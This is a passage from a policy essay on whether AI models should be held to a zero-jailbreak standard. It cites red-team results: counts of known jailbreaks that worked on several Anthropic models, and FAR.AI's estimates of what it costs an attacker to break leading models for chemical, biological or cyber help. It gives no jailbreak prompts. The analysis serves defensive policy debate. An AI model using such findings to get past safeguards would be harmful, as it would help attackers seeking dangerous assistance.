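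Anthropic replied that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no company can prevent every jailbreak. The evidence supports this. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security group 0DIN tried its collection of known jailbreaks on three of Anthropic's models. Before the shutdown interrupted the test, 130 had worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Other testers found no public jailbreak that worked on Fable 5, so the count depends on which jailbreaks people try and what they accept as success. But a standard of zero would have ruled out both older models well before Fable 5.

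The administration answered that other models were less capable than Mythos and so posed less risk. This argument narrows the standard but justifies it only briefly. By October, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5 in hacking tests, and no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A rule against any bypass would soon apply to every new leading hosted model, while attackers used open-weight ones.

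The government did not insist on zero jailbreaks. It approved Fable 5's return on the same day that Anthropic wrote that it expected people to find more, some of them harmful. Officials accepted a model that was harder to jailbreak, on the understanding that Anthropic would tell them when someone succeeded and let them test the next model before release.

A standard could instead require a minimum level of protection and allow some failures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents such a standard from the research organisation FAR.AI, made up entirely of defences that at least some developers already use. FAR.AI also measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.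 In June, however, the government had shut down one of the two models that withstood them because of a single narrow bypass.

Making jailbreaks expensive is a better defense against hacking than against biological weapons. If breaking a model costs $10,000, most criminals will use something cheaper, but a group planning to kill thousands of people may pay. For biological weapons, a provider also has to detect attempts to find a jailbreak before one succeeds, or keep the dangerous ability out of the public model.
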